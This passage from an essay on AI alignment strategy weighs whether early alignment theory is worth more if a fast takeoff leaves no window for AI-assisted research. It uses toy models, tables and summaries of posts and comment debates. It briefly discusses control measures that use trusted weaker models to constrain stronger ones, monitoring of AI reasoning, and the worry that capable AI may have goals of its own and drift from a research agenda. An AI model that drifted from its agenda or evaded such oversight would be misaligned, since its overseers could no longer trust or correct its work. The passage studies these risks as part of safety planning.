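Other assumptions give results in between. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* suggests that when people can't guess the difficulty of research even to within a factor of ten, they should treat every doubling of the total work as equally likely to bring success. Cotra's picture of three or four leaps suggests another possibility, in which the theory needs four ideas in sequence, each taking five years on average. The table shows how many percentage points the extra year adds in each case.

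| What the theory needs | With the window | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| One idea, 20 years on average | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Anything from 1 to 1,000 years, each doubling equally likely | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Four ideas in sequence, 20 years in total on average | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| About 25 years, give or take 5 | 7.9 | 0.004 |

Whether a shorter window makes early theory more valuable depends on how many ideas the theory needs. The answer for one idea is the opposite of the answer for four in a row, even if both take the same time on average. A single idea might come in the first year, but four are very unlikely to come that quickly, and five years of work has only about a 2 percent chance of producing them all.

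### Which case is closest to alignment theory

A shorter window makes early theory more valuable if that theory has a real chance of being enough without AI's help in the window. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* points out that the rule about doublings fails when a job includes a large, predictable amount of work on top of the uncertain part. No total smaller than that predictable amount can succeed. Soares's 25-year chains would be predictable work of this kind.

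The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against confident estimates of the minimum work a problem will take. But people can sometimes see that a solution isn't close even when they don't know how hard the problem is. ARC's methods can't yet explain the simplest networks, so its programme is unlikely to be within five or six human years of completion. The lower rows of the table are probably more accurate for a complete theory of alignment.

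The condition also treats theory as useless until it is finished, which is too strict. A commenter on the essay questioned this assumption, and its author agreed that it isn't always a good one. A proof that a popular design can't be made safe would help even if the rest of the theory were never finished, and so might a workable design for an agent that accepts being switched off. Each of these results has its own S, and some may need only a few years. The case for doing theory before a fast takeoff is much stronger for such results than for the whole theory.

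Theorists also don't know in advance whether there will be a window. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a takeoff that leaves none, and that otherwise AI does 20 years of work. If the theory depends on one idea, the extra year adds 1.9 points on average, and about 40 percent of this gain comes from the fast takeoff. If the theory takes about 25 years, the extra year adds 6.3 points, practically all from the slower takeoffs. So someone who expects a long programme has a good reason to start early, because AI might otherwise run out of time just before the end, rather than because there might be no window at all.

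### Better than the alternatives, or better than before

A fast takeoff can make theory the best kind of alignment research by making other kinds less useful, even if theory is no more useful than before. Much other alignment research needs a long enough window. For example, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* expects developers to use each generation of AI to help align the next, but they can't do this if capability jumps past the generation they were relying on.

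Suppose a team can spend a year either on theory or on tools that make AI researchers 10 percent more productive. If those researchers would otherwise do 20 years' worth of work in the window, the tools raise that to 22.

| Points added by a year of work | Theory, with window | Tools, with window | Theory, no window | Tools, no window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One idea, 20 years on average | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 0 |
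| About 25 years, give or take 5 | 7.9 | 15.5 | 0.004 | 0 |

In both rows, the tools are the better choice if there is a window, and theory is the better choice if there isn't. But losing the window makes theory more valuable only in the top row. In the bottom row, theory becomes the better choice because the tools are then worth nothing.

Arguments for doing theory first often establish only that theory would be the best remaining kind of alignment research. One example is Byrnes's argument that people must prepare before his new method takes off. That is enough for someone who will do alignment research anyway, but a funder or a person choosing a career could also support something else, such as an agreement to pause. In the 25-year case without a window, suppose a year of policy work has a 1 in 1,000 chance of creating a window in which AI can do 20 years of work. The policy work then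 adds 0.05 points, about 12 times as much as a year of theory. In the single-idea case, a year of policy work would need a nearly 8 percent chance of creating the window to match a year of theory.

### The case for giving up on fast takeoffs

Some people would therefore plan mainly for slower takeoffs, because they think little can be done about fast ones. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* considers a future in which powerful AI comes soon, takeoff is sudden, and AI isn't aligned without special effort. In the discussion, its author calls such worlds "pretty doomed" and recommends spreading bets across different possible futures. The author also fears that focusing on these worlds leads people to costly and uncooperative plans, such as trusting one winning project to get everything right, and says this thinking led to OpenAI. If any of the three conditions is false,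 more cooperative plans tend to look better, and they do less damage when they fail.

A commenter on Nesov's post went further, saying that short timelines very likely mean everyone dies and that arguments for doing theory anyway mostly make people feel better about what they already do. The commenter thought governance was much more tractable.

The reasoning behind this view also applies outside AI. A 50 percent chance of success could mean that the outcome is still open and effort could change it. It could also mean that success is either almost impossible or almost certain and nobody knows which, so effort makes little difference. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) considers this problem for humanity's chance of achieving a great future.

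A low chance of surviving a fast takeoff doesn't by itself show that preparing for one is wasted effort. In the single-idea case, losing the window lowers the chance of success from 71 to 22 percent, but an extra year of theory then raises that chance by more than it would have with the window. Near-impossible odds are a reason to spend the year on slower takeoffs instead only if there is reason to think the odds can't be raised, such as a large known minimum of serial work.

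Another argument for concentrating on fast takeoffs is that fewer people will ever prepare for them. According to *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI risk*, the danger in a fast takeoff never looks much more obvious than it did beforehand, so the people who already worry about catastrophe do most of the alignment research that ever gets done. In a slow takeoff, many of the same problems show up in ordinary products and industry works on them, so the worried minority should look for problems that industry will neglect. Companies would probably try simple versions of some well-known proposals anyway, such as having AI systems debate each other to help people judge them. Alignment theory is less likely to come out of product development, so it may be worth doing in a slow takeoff too.

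*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) tried to quantify a similar choice between preparing for AI that arrives within 20 years and preparing for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. By the median guesses of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, work on it was 1.5 times as well targeted, and the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total. If the value of an extra unit of work is inversely proportional to the total work on that problem, preparing for early AI is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as valuable as preparing for late AI. But in another version of the calculation, where work on a problem attracts more work later, preparing for late AI was about 1.5 times as valuable as preparing for early AI.

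These old guesses are about dates, but the point about total work also applies to takeoff speeds, because much less theory gets done in a world without a window. It applies only while the problem's difficulty is very uncertain. Cotton-Barratt advises people who have a better idea of the difficulty to model it directly, and a model in which the problem is known to need at least a large amount of work can give the opposite answer.

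### Forethought on leverage

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also considers how good the future would be if people kept control, which the success condition leaves out. It defines "leverage" as the impact a strategy would have if a particular scenario came true, regardless of how likely that scenario is. For work against an AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover.

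Forethought's analysis compares full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. It doesn't compare takeoff speeds directly, but Forethought expects faster takeoffs on shorter timelines. It also expects a faster takeoff to be more dangerous, because the most promising defences use weaker, trusted models to constrain stronger ones, and these defences work less well if capability rises quickly. Safety work would then have more risk to remove. But Forethought also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable if automation came in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because early automation makes it more likely that a handful of people seize power. Reducing the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

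If the same discount applied to a takeoff without a window, the extra year of theory would easily pass this test in the single-idea case, where it becomes 2.7 times as effective, but would fail completely in the 25-year case. How the theory's difficulty is distributed therefore matters much more than adjusting for the value of the future.

Forethought concludes that people who understand the field and can start at once probably have the most leverage if automation comes near the early end of a two-to-ten-year range. Funders have more leverage near the late end, partly because a slower takeoff might give them a long time to pay for human-level AI researchers. Current alignment theorists can start at once, so this gives some support to preparing for the faster scenarios. But the analysis is a rough note, and its two sets of estimates are guesses that its authors say could easily have been different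 on another day.

The case for early theory doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues that even in a smooth takeoff with many optimistic assumptions, people would need deep solutions to some hard alignment problems early on.

### Theory about the wrong systems

So far, a year of early theory has been treated as worth the same as a year of theory during the window. It may be worth less, because early theorists have to guess what the dangerous systems will be like. Toby Ord called this problem nearsightedness in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safe may later find that another kind mattered more, that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway, or that better tools would have made the work much easier. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done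 at the time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

He was writing when many experts expected human-level AI in 25 to 35 years. It may now be only a few years away, so theorists know more about the systems they will face, unless Byrnes is right that a new method will replace language models. In that case, a theory of how language models generalize might be no use when it is most needed.

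This risk lowers the value of early theory whether or not there is a window. Suppose only a quarter of early theory applies to the systems that arrive. In the single-idea case without a window, the extra year would add 1.2 points instead of 3.8. With a window, it would add 0.4 instead of 1.4, assuming AI researchers, who can study the real system, do only relevant work. A window also gives people a chance to discover that the early theory is wrong. Without one, they might build a system on a false assumption and find out too late.

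Ord also counted serial work as a reason to start early. He was less certain about this than about any other consideration in the essay, and the business examples he knew of needed a head start of a couple of years at most.

Theory could also make matters worse by helping people build more capable AI. Under the success condition, a year of theory that brings arrival forward by a year achieves nothing, since it removes as much early research time as it adds. If it also helped cause a sudden jump, it could shorten the window as well. The risk depends on the subject. A definition of an agent that accepts correction would help little in making agents smarter, but a detailed account of how the cortex learns might be the discovery that Byrnes expects to lead to superintelligence. Theorists who take his scenario seriously therefore have reason to study what brains value separately from how brains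 learn, and to be careful about what they publish.

### Unfinished theory as instructions for AI

Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a hopelessly incomplete theory can be useful, because people can give it to AI researchers as a prompt and ask them to continue it. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. So it can make sense to work on questions that would take people decades, even if AI researchers are only months away. Nesov thinks this matters most for agent foundations and decision theory. Research on the insides of language models, or on keeping untrusted AI under control, is more likely to be useful soon anyway.

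Wen and colleagues' agents did better when given different starting directions but worse when given a large pool of ready-made ideas. This suggests that a good question may be more useful than a detailed plan to an AI doing research, though those agents could test their ideas within hours.

In a reply to the post, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that somebody has to decide to have the AI researchers continue the work. If a company's leaders don't respect a line of theory, their AI workforce probably won't pursue it, unless the AI recognises its value and persuades them. Jurkovic concluded that theorists should put much more effort into being credible and into agreeing on how their work would reduce the danger. In Jurkovic's view, they should also build the credentials and contacts that would get them hired to supervise AI researchers, and leave projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering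 is cheap.

John Wentworth disagreed, arguing that no company has much of a lead and that if even one of them keeps selling models nearly as good as its best, theorists can direct AIs that do research without anyone's approval. He therefore thought theorists should practise using AI productively. Lucas Teixeira replied that companies have far more computing power than anyone else, and will probably keep more of it for their own research once AI can do that research. Outsiders might then make faster progress than before and still fall further behind. Wentworth doubted that alignment research needs so much computing power.

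Thane Ruthenis thought that companies might stop selling their best models because the models had become too useful for cyberattacks, or because the companies could make more money by using them to run their own businesses. Companies might also sell access only to large, wealthy customers. When progress accelerates, a 90-day delay could put outsiders as far behind as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4. Ruthenis suggested that an organization friendly to alignment research arrange early access with a company such as Anthropic.

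Events in 2026 support both Wentworth and Ruthenis. The AI session behind the 3SUM and shortest-paths result was short enough that a theorist may not need a data centre to do important work. But it ran on an internal Anthropic model, and in a short window, waiting even a few weeks for access could use up most of the time.

The safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful, but granted that a half-finished paper on decision theory would be better than nothing. But if the theory rests on a mistake, giving it to AI researchers could entrench the mistake. It might be better to give them less guidance of higher quality, perhaps on methods or how to check results. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected that theorists like the argument because it justifies what they already do. That is a good reason to ask people outside the field how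 much early theory would help, but it isn't evidence that it would help little.

Another commenter objected that AI able to help this much will probably have goals of its own. This is a problem for both Nesov's argument and the plan to leave theory entirely to AI, because both need AI that will follow a research agenda in good faith. A clear agenda makes it easier to notice when the AI drifts from it, but people still need to be able to tell good work from bad.

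### Adding and multiplying

The strength of Nesov's argument depends on how human and AI research combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two models. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, no matter who does it. If AI eventually does most of that research, what humans do before it arrives is a small contribution. In the multiplicative model, people manage AI researchers, and progress is limited by how well they can direct and judge the work. The better they understand the subject, the more they get out of every AI, so each unit of understanding they gain now might be worth ten times as much when they are managing AIs.

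The success condition T + kW ≥ S is additive. To include direction, let m be the share of AI's work that turns out to be useful:

T + mkW ≥ S.

Suppose AI does 40 years of work in the window and half of it is useful, again giving 20 useful years. If an extra year of early theory raised the useful share from 50 to 55 percent, it would add two years of useful AI work as well as the year itself. This would add 4.0 points instead of 1.4 in the single-idea case, and 22.6 instead of 7.9 in the 25-year case. The increase of five percentage points is invented, but it illustrates how early theory can contribute more by modestly improving the direction of AI work than it does directly.

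The benefit of better direction shrinks in proportion to the window. If AI could do only four years of work, the extra year would add 0.2 years of useful AI research, and with no window it would add none. Nesov's argument therefore applies only if there is some window, while the argument for doing theory first holds even without one, as long as people can get far enough on their own. If the jump takes one afternoon, nobody has time to give an AI an agenda. But even in four weeks, AI could do what would take people years, and spending that work on the wrong questions would be a great waste.

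A commenter on *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* accepted that judging AI's work would be a bottleneck, but didn't think becoming an expert was the best way to ease it. Better methods of supervision, such as monitoring an AI's reasoning or having AIs debate, would let people use stronger models at the same level of risk, and would help with every research problem at once. The reply was that nobody can measure that level of risk without more basic science, which requires the kind of research the commenter wanted to put second. The commenter answered that it would be enough for a company's safety team to be equally worried by both plans.

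Both may be right about different tasks. Supervision methods can help show whether an AI is cheating, but a theorist can't use them to discover that a definition of safe shutdown has left out the machines the AI might build. Another reader described a similar experience with language models, which were useful mainly for questions the reader could almost answer already, because on other questions the reader couldn't pick out the right answer from a series of convincing wrong ones.

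### What theorists could work on

A theorist preparing for a takeoff with no window needs results that people can use without further help from AI. A broad theory that is 80 percent complete may be no use to an engineer. It may be better to assume a particular kind of AI and solve the problem for that kind, which Cotton-Barratt mentions as a possible approach if AI comes soon. For the shutdown problem, this could mean finding out whether developers can train agents with incomplete preferences using present methods, and how much performance they would lose. Proofs that a design can't work are also useful, since a company can act on them in a day by not building it. The risk is that the assumptions turn out to be wrong and the result doesn't apply to any AI that gets built.

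If the theorist expects a window of a few weeks, it matters less whether the work is finished and more whether AI can continue it and people can judge the result. One reply to *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* suggested concentrating on ways to verify an approach and on finding out whether it could work at all. It makes sense to do the hard part first, because there is no point in handing over an easy part whose value depends on an unsolved problem. Having several lines of theory also helps, since AI can pursue them all at once and one fundamental mistake won't ruin everything. Some of the preparation has to be human experience, because a theorist who has spent years seeing definitions fail will be quicker to spot a bad one.

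The commenter who preferred work on supervision also saw a place for theory. The commenter's list of things to do before crunch time included the research needed to use AI safely at all, problems that AI will be slow to speed up, such as very conceptual ones, and problems that a few years of human work could turn into ones that AI can solve quickly. ARC's theory was the example of the last kind. ARC might find a precise standard for what counts as an explanation of a neural network, so that AI could search for explanations and a computer could score them.

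Suppose a theorist working on corrigibility spends two years turning "the agent doesn't resist correction" into a precise definition, and collects fifty examples of agents that satisfied earlier versions but were still dangerous. If there is no window, this work probably won't make anyone's AI safe. If the window is four weeks, AI researchers can start by looking for a design that avoids all fifty failures, and the theorist will know what kind of mistake to look for in that design.
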